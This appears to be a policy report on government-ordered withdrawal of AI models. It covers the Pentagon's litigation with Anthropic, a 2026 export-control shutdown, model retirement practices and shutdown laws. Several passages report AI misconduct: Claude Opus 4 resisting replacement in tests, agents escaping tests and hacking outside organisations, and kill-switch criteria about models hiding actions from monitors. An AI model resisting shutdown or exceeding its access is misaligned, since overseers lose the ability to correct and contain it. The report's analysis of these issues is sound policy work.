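Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer agreed that judges should be able to review national security decisions, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker defence of a ban on unrelated business, which the government itself did not try to justify.

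The government had already appealed against Lin's March injunction. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the finding under the 2018 act while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement in wartime. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

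On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, and that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

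The courts differed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Under the 2018 act, a court can find that Anthropic might manipulate Claude without having to call an American company an adversary.

The 2018 act also normally requires the government to notify a supplier and hear its response before acting, but it lets an agency act immediately if national security is urgently at stake. Hegseth used that exception, and the majority accepted it.

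Different wording can explain only part of the split, because both courts considered free speech and due process and reached opposite conclusions, relying largely on the same four-page memo. They disagreed about how far judges should trust the Pentagon's predictions, and about whether a supplier's open refusal is evidence that it might later act secretly.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the hearing in May, where Judge Katsas said that the Pentagon would soon need a new model and that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". Tests of the installed version could therefore offer only limited reassurance. Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

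The Pentagon's concern has some basis, because it cannot fully inspect a model and has to rely partly on its trust in the developer, and Anthropic had openly said that there were lawful tasks it did not want Claude to do. But a company that states its objections in advance and offers to help its customer leave is not behaving like a saboteur. The majority's reasoning is also hard to confine to Anthropic. All large models are opaque and all developers replace them often, so any developer that insists on a usage restriction could face the same finding. The government could reply that a developer with no restrictions has no declared reason to interfere, but that would confirm that the restriction exposes a company to exclusion.

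CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves suppliers uncertain about what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

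On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

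For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 act. Lin's ruling removes the other designation and the wider boycott, so military contractors can still use Claude for unrelated business.

### The export-control order of June 12

Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent a letter citing national security powers and ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

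CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to tell which users were American. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

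American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule was designed for cases such as a foreign engineer in an American laboratory, whose employer can check a passport. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but not their citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French student in Boston and cut off an American on holiday in Paris. A business customer might also have thousands of employees using one account. Anthropic could have asked every user for proof of citizenship, but it could not have built and tested a system to do that in one evening.

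The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. The company said it had received only verbal evidence and had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. In its view, the bypass was narrow and exposed no capability that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, lacked. It warned that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model.

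Anthropic had much to lose from the order and an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The government had reason to move fast, because if the safeguards fail on a model that is good at finding software flaws, attackers benefit from every extra day of access. But a ban on foreigners was a poor fit for that danger, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The order reduced the risk from Americans only because Anthropic could not comply without closing the service to everyone.

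In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to the procedure, and asked for a process set out in statute that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Some access returned on June 26, two weeks after the shutdown. On June 30 the government lifted the restrictions after reaching terms with Anthropic out of court. The company had obeyed the order throughout while publicly arguing against it.

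### What customers lost in June

Customers got no warning, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* describes the technology world as "scrambling". Any product that sent its requests only to Fable 5 would have stopped working until someone redirected them to another model.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, however, and so did its competitors' products. A programmer could often return to an older Claude model by changing a name in a settings file, although the answers might be worse. Fable 5 was also only three days old. Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but few of them can have come to depend on it so soon. A hospital would not normally have finished testing it, let alone relied on it for discharge letters.

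The lack of serious disruption is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the government suddenly switched off a model that companies had used for a year. Their software and staff would have adapted to it, and an older substitute might no longer be available.

The order left a longer-lasting problem for companies that build on American models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for the law firm's clients, advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep the models running for Americans, but they would require every user to prove their citizenship and would give foreign customers more reason to choose a developer outside the United States.

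### How the two cases compare

| | Pentagon phase-out | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| What the government ordered | Federal agencies had to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon had to remove it from its systems | Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals from two models |
| Notice | Up to six months, then a 180-day removal deadline | None |
| Time taken | About seven months at the Pentagon, but hours or days at some civilian agencies | Less than a day |
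| Reasons given | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after it sued | A letter without details, and a verbal explanation |
| Substitutes | Mainly ChatGPT and Grok | Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors |
| Review | Two courts, which disagreed | No court ruling before the order ended |
| Reversal | Lin set aside part of it, but the Pentagon has moved to other models | Partial after 14 days, full after 18 |

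Much of the difference in speed came from where the models ran. Anthropic served Fable 5 from computers it controlled and could stop answering requests at once. It did not control the copies of Claude inside the Pentagon's classified systems, so the Pentagon had to find and replace them itself. An authority can withdraw a model quickly by ordering the developer to do so if the developer hosts it, but it also needs customers' cooperation if they run their own copies.

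Neither order had quite the effect its wording suggested. The June order was written to cover foreigners, but it also shut out Americans. Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor, but Lin suspended it after a month, and the government never found a legal basis for it. By then some customers had started to leave, as Arthur Andersen's clients did before the verdict. Anthropic was much less exposed than Andersen because most of Anthropic's customers did not need government permission to use its product.

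Court review worked only in the slower case. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after the announcement, and the June order lasted 18 days. A developer facing a short suspension may therefore find negotiating faster than suing, even if it has a strong legal claim. This gives the government considerable power to obtain terms that no judge has examined.

The two orders also differed in how fully they could be reversed. Anthropic still had the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it could offer the same models again as soon as the government agreed. It also still has the Claude models that the Pentagon used, but the Pentagon has signed up other suppliers and retrained its staff, and no court has required it to resume using Claude. Even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, it may recover only the right to compete for the Pentagon's work.

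## What does an orderly retirement of a model require?

An orderly retirement gives customers enough notice to test a replacement and makes someone responsible for checking the decisions that the old model influenced. Developers routinely retire models and usually give business customers two to six months to move. Developers' promises are weaker when a government orders the withdrawal, and those promises cover access to the model but not its lasting effects on the organisations that used it.

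### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the models they plan to retire, usually with a shutdown date and a suggested replacement. For models available through its API, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice, or three months for image models and specialised versions. Preview models may get much less, such as two weeks. A customer's fine-tuned version of a model shuts down on the same day as the original.

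In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In 2025 it gave customers about six months' notice before retiring Claude Opus 3, but for every retirement it announced in 2026, the notice was 60 to 62 days. It also publishes the earliest likely retirement date for each current model. Fable 5, released in June 2026, should stay available until at least June 2027.

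Customers who buy access to a model through another company may get different terms. Google and Amazon set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. DigitalOcean, a cloud reseller, normally emails customers 14 days before a retirement, but may change the notice period to match the developer's schedule.

A company may give less notice than its published minimum. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API on January 14, 2027. The models appear to qualify for six months' notice but received three, and OpenAI's list gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. A customer on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

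OpenAI could shorten any of its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons, and a government order to withdraw a model would almost certainly qualify. Customers can therefore rely least on the six-month notice period when a regulator is involved.

Developers also decide what happens to the weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number, but it describes preserving the weights as low-cost. The promise would be little help if a court dissolved Anthropic, because it lasts only for the company's lifetime.

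Safety is one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes took harmful actions when the test left it no acceptable way to prevent its replacement. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if retirement is less final, but it has not shown that they do. It also considers it possible, though speculative, that retirement affects a model's welfare. It now interviews models about their preferences when it retires them, but does not promise to act on the answers.

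Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through this whole process, in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still use it, so its retirement was only partial. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that consumers got no notice period, while API customers kept the model. Users protested, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for paying users. On August 12 he added that if OpenAI ever did retire the model, "we will give plenty of notice".

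On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking Altman's promise. The accusation had some merit, since OpenAI now gives most API customers at least three months' notice.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that newer models had become warmer and better at creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates demand. Only paying users had been able to choose GPT-4o since August, so if OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, the share among those who could choose it was higher.

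When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it gave organisations more time than individuals. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. OpenAI automatically switched everyone's old conversations to newer models.

### What did its users lose?

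In the largest study of the protests, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined a set of categories and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into them. The model excluded posts too vague to interpret and labeled the remaining 57,419 by main theme, any reasons given for keeping GPT-4o, and any demands.

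About 40% of the usable posts gave a reason. The table shows how common each reason was among those posts. The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could give two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
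| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help with work, study or daily life, and a shared history | 11% |

Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted to keep or regain access. Only 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better replacement, and 1% asked for compensation. Of all usable posts, 2% were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. Most of these campaigners did not want to move to another model, so they were not asking for a smoother transition.

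Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, reached similar findings with a smaller sample of 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read every post and found signs of emotional attachment in 27% and of dependence for work in 13%. One user wrote of a companion they had created in ChatGPT, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another described losing the model without notice as a huge blow to their creative business.

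Lai also found that 52% of posts saying OpenAI had forced the change on people complained about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice barely or not at all. Only 31 posts described the change as forced, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people might object less if they could keep the old model for a while and choose when to switch.

Neither study can show what GPT-4o's users in general thought, because both cover people who cared enough to post under a protest hashtag and miss anyone who liked GPT-5 or never noticed the change. In Wu's data, each account posted about ten times on average, so a small group of campaigners may account for much of the result. Even if all 6,270 accounts belonged to people who still used GPT-4o every day in January, they would make up about 6% of the daily users Fortune estimated.

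The data also ended about six weeks after the retirement, too early to tell whether people adapted. Wu's percentages are approximate. One person and five AI models had rechecked the reasons in 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but nobody had yet checked the themes or demands the same way.

Many users complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running 14 scripted conversations, most of them with someone in distress, on GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models. All three scored between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.2 against 8.4, but more likely to give advice that it should have left to a professional.

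An AI judge did the scoring, using a product that the researchers' own company sells. A scripted conversation of ten messages also cannot reproduce a relationship built over months, so a replacement could match the old model on a test like this and still be a poor substitute in the eyes of someone who had built their habits around the original. But users who miss GPT-4o's manner may also be safer with its successor if they are ever in danger.

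### What stays behind after shutdown

Even if every customer switches without trouble, some effects of a model outlast it. *AI Debris* sorts these effects into six types, including lost public trust and lasting harm to particular people. A hospital that stops using a triage model may still have patients waiting in the order the model suggested. Its nurses may keep applying the model's cut-offs from habit, or may have lost practice at judging urgency themselves. The model's ratings stay in patients' records, where a later reader could mistake them for a nurse's opinion. If a rating is wrong, the hospital, the software company and the developer can each claim that someone else should correct it.

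The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The system treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Switching the system off did not cancel these debts. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Officials and harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm, so the case doesn't show how much of it the software caused.

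The evidence from companies is thinner. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Nobody outside the company knows whether the tool changed how its recruiters judged candidates afterwards, and *AI Debris* acknowledges that any lasting effect on them is a guess.

The paper proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing a system. An organisation would decide in advance what should trigger a withdrawal and preserve the system's outputs when one occurs. It would then check its data, working methods and staff skills for lasting effects, give people a way to challenge past decisions, and name an officer responsible for any remaining problems. The paper reports no organisation that has tried the protocol.

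The protocol's main weakness is that organisations must document their own failures, which could help anyone who wants to sue them. The paper acknowledges this and predicts that few will volunteer. It suggests that regulators or large customers should require the protocol, and that the law should protect honest reporting, as it does in aviation. That protection would need limits, because a patient harmed by a bad rating might need those documents to prove it.

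### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers retirement in two parts of its AI Risk Management Framework. Under Govern 1.7, organisations should have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN 1.7*). Under Manage 2.4, they should decide who can bypass or switch off a system that is not working as intended. The accompanying advice, in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, includes planning a backup, setting thresholds for switching off, and preserving evidence for regulators and courts.

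Two other recommendations in NIST's framework are just as useful for a retirement. *Govern* recommends an inventory of AI systems with the names of the people responsible for them, and *Manage* recommends considering alternatives that do not use AI. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it. NIST describes its suggestions as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety".

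Australia's technical standard for government AI is firmer, because it sets out what agencies "must" do. Its *Decommission* chapter consists of statements 40 to 42. Statement 40 requires the agency to define in a plan what it is shutting down, analyse the impact, and warn staff, partners and users early. Statement 41 requires it to keep its compliance records, then shut down and wipe the system's servers and storage. Statement 42 covers final documentation and reporting.

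Wiping everything is sensible for an agency that runs its own system, although it could destroy evidence if an appeal or lawsuit is pending. An agency that uses a developer's model through an API has no weights to wipe, and its main problem is how to continue its work immediately after the model is withdrawn. Neither the NIST provisions nor statements 40 and 41 set a minimum notice period. They are easiest to follow when an organisation picks its own retirement date, but in a forced withdrawal the government picks it.

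### A 30-day plan for a hospital group

Suppose a regulator finds that Larkfield's model underrates chest pain in women and orders the company to withdraw it in 30 days. Northmoor, a fictional group of six hospitals, has 900 emergency patients a day and uses triage software built on the model. The software reads a nurse's notes on each patient and suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient, but the nurse makes the final decision. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

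On day 1 Northmoor tells its nurses to ignore the software's rating for anyone with chest pain. By day 3 it has listed everything that uses the model. Besides the triage software, it finds a staffing forecast that relies on the urgency ratings and a telephone advice line that uses the model through a reseller, which will cut off access a week early. If Northmoor had kept an up-to-date list, as a bank does in its living will, this step would have taken an hour.

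Northmoor prepares a fallback before it looks for a substitute, because the substitute might fail its tests. Nurses can rate patients with a printed scale, as they did before they had the software. If this takes two extra minutes per patient, the group needs 30 more hours of nursing time a day, or about four eight-hour shifts. Each hospital tries the scale for one night in the first week and finds that its newest nurses have never used it.

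From day 4 to day 14, the software company connects a rival developer's model and Northmoor tests it on 3,000 past cases, including 300 patients who turned out to need urgent care. The old model identifies 282 of them and the new one 276. A gap of six could easily be chance, but the models miss different kinds of patients. The new model handles chest pain well but misses ten elderly patients with serious infections, while the old one misses three. The software company adjusts its instructions to the new model, and Northmoor repeats the test on different cases.

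Approval could take longer than the testing. Many countries regulate triage software as a medical device, so the software company may need approval to change the model inside it. If approval doesn't arrive by day 30, Northmoor will have to use the printed scale until it does.

Both models then rate every new patient for 12 days, but nurses see only the old model's ratings. The two disagree on 6% of the 10,800 patients, or 54 a day, and senior nurses look at each disagreement. Northmoor switches one hospital to the new model on day 27 and the rest on day 28, which leaves two days to return to the old model if something goes wrong.

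During the same weeks, 240 triage nurses attend an hour's training in groups of 12. They practise with cases that the new model tends to misjudge, because they have learned to watch for the old model's mistakes. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, its analysts had to make the same adjustment.

For each patient, Northmoor also keeps the nurse's notes, the model's version and rating, and the nurse's final decision. It keeps the old model's answers to the test cases too, because it can't query the model after day 30.

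The review of past decisions starts with the 400 Northmoor patients still waiting for heart appointments. Their places in line depended partly on the old ratings, and doctors reassess them by day 10. The doctors then read the files of 1,100 women who came in with chest pain over the past year, got a low rating and went home. At ten minutes per file, this takes about 183 hours, so the work continues after the model is retired. Northmoor puts one named doctor in charge of finishing it and contacting anyone who needs treatment.

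### If the notice is 90 minutes

| Step | With 30 days | With 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Takes three days | Fails unless a current list already exists |
| Fallback | Nurses rehearse it in the first week | Works only if they have practised it and extra staff can come in |
| Testing a substitute | 3,000 past cases, then a repeat | Fails |
| Parallel running | 12 days | Fails, and cannot happen later without the old model |
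| Records | Northmoor saves them as it goes | Works if Northmoor already stores its own logs |
| Staff retraining | 20 sessions | Fails, apart from a one-page warning |
| Review of past decisions | Starts in the first week | Can still happen if the records survive |

With only 90 minutes, Northmoor should start moving to the printed scale at once and use the remaining time to save what it can't get later. If the 3,000 test cases are ready, it can run them all through the old model at about 33 a minute, which a commercial service can easily handle. Over the following weeks, it can compare a substitute's answers with the old model's. But the hospitals would probably be without triage software for most of a month, and patients would wait longer until enough extra nurses arrived. Northmoor could avoid much of this by testing a second model every year and getting it approved in advance.

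Longer notice can also harm patients. If Northmoor had not told its nurses to ignore the ratings for chest pain, 30 more days of the old model would have put women at risk. A regulator can reduce this risk by banning the dangerous use immediately and giving customers longer to replace the model's other uses.

This is harder when the danger comes from other people's misuse of the model, as the US government feared with Fable 5. Larkfield could cut off the general public on day 1 and keep serving hospitals until day 30, but only if it already knew which customers were hospitals. A list of hospitals would be much easier to keep than the proof of citizenship Anthropic lacked in June, since there are far fewer hospitals than users and hospitals have good reason to register.

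## Which laws let a government stop a model or close its developer?

The European Union has a law for taking general-purpose AI models off the market, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The United States has no equivalent, although members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic have all proposed one. Neither the EU law nor the U.S. proposals would close a developer. A state could try to close one by revoking its charter, but a court would probably look for a milder remedy first.

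### Uses, models and developers

The table sorts the main powers by what they stop and who decides.

| Target | An agency or minister decides | A court decides |
|---|---|---|
| One use of a model | National regulators in the EU can order a high-risk AI system off the market | A US court approved a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition for security |
| A model | The European Commission can have it withdrawn; under a proposed US law, the homeland security secretary could too | Under Anthropic's proposal, California's attorney general would ask a court to block it |
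| A developer | No AI law provides for this | A state can sue to revoke a company's charter; a British minister can ask a court to wind one up |

In 2026 the US government stopped Claude models with export controls and supply chain law, although Congress wrote neither with unsafe AI in mind.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the Commission, which oversees general-purpose models such as GPT-5, and national regulators, which oversee most systems built for particular tasks. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls this a hybrid model.

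*Article 93*, published by the European Commission, lets the Commission "request" that a developer meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are closer to orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores one. Under *Article 101*, also published by the Commission, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

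Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must evaluate a model and have a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the EU as a whole before it can demand risk-reducing measures. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing the model from the market, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would argue that the harshest measure needs at least as much evidence as a milder one. That argument would have a good chance of succeeding, because EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate.

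The article doesn't set a minimum notice period either. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can end the case by making the developer's promises binding. According to *Article 94*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can change the size of a fine, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The measure stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

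National regulators have a similar power over particular uses. If a system breaks the Act's rules, they can make the company fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, according to ai-act-law.eu. The European Commission's *Article 79* lets the regulator restrict or ban the system if the company doesn't act. Even a paperwork failure, such as not registering a high-risk system, can eventually lead to withdrawal under the European Commission's *Article 83*.

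However, most of the duties that regulators would enforce against high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date is for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. If Northmoor, the fictional hospital group, were in the EU, its regulator would have to use medical device law to remove faulty triage software before that date.

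### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

As of December 6, 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

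The inquiries concern AI agents that broke out of tests in summer 2026. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

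The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover these incidents. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear which rule applies when a model leaves a laboratory test and attacks a real company. The exemption is harder for OpenAI to claim because its agent combined an unreleased model with a version of GPT, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If that version was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would be difficult to apply to it.

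Even if the Commission finds a breach, it will probably impose a fine or accept binding commitments rather than order a withdrawal. The companies appear to have erred in how they contained their tests, and withdrawing a released model from European customers would do little to correct that.

### The American shutdown bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it.

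The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions by rule every year.

DHS could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of the following, outside structured testing:

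- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

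The bill sets no standard of proof beyond the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) own determination. DHS must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence in making it. The response must be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to tell customers about the order as soon as practicable, but they would not be guaranteed advance notice. It would also have to preserve the weights, so a mistaken order would not destroy the model. DHS would check compliance, if necessary by inspecting the company's premises.

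The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a developer with $40 billion in annual sales would owe more than the EU's maximum fine after 60 days.

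The definitions leave several gaps. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, might not count as a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June export-control order would probably not count either, because the concern was that people would misuse the model. Read literally, the revenue test could also exempt a model in the year of its release, because the model earned nothing the year before. The bill covers systems that companies offer through an API, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", which may not include weights that anyone can download.

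Supporters make a narrower argument that is easier to accept. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off models on its own servers within a day, but stopping thousands of agents already running on customers' computers may be much harder. The bill would also have DHS consider requiring ways to move customers to a backup or an older version, which would help a hospital like Northmoor more than a shutdown power would.

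At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, Lieu would have to reintroduce the bill. House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, so a new version would have an influential sponsor.

### California's plan and Anthropic's alternative

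In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. On November 18, 2026 he released recommendations that go further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), developers would have to create verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could "order an immediate shutdown in an emergency". The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to limit the use of AI to design its successors.

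These recommendations need legislation to take effect. A bill would have to define an emergency, name the official who decides, and set out how a developer could appeal. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

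In an October 15 letter, Anthropic had asked Newsom to give the decision to a judge (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, 2026). Outside evaluators would report any dangers they found to the state's attorney general, who could go to court if a catastrophe seemed likely soon. The judge could forbid the developer to release the model, use it internally or develop it further. Unlike the House bill, the proposal could apply before an incident and to an unreleased model.

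Anthropic agreed in the letter that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but it warned that a law about shutdowns alone could give false comfort. It preferred narrower steps, such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer. Five days later, OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations, which supported shutdown controls and auditors inside AI companies, but not court orders to block models.

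Both companies' positions suit their interests. The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw models without asking a judge, so Anthropic has good reason to want judges involved. OpenAI's recommendations would leave it with more say over when to use the controls.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training would stop a dangerous model before anyone depended on it, avoiding most of the disruption that withdrawal causes. But officials would have to judge a model that did not exist yet, with much less evidence than they would have after release. Axios reported that David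 Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### What state laws already require

Three states have passed laws specifically for developers of the most advanced models. All three rely on disclosure and fines, and none provides for closing a developer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature.

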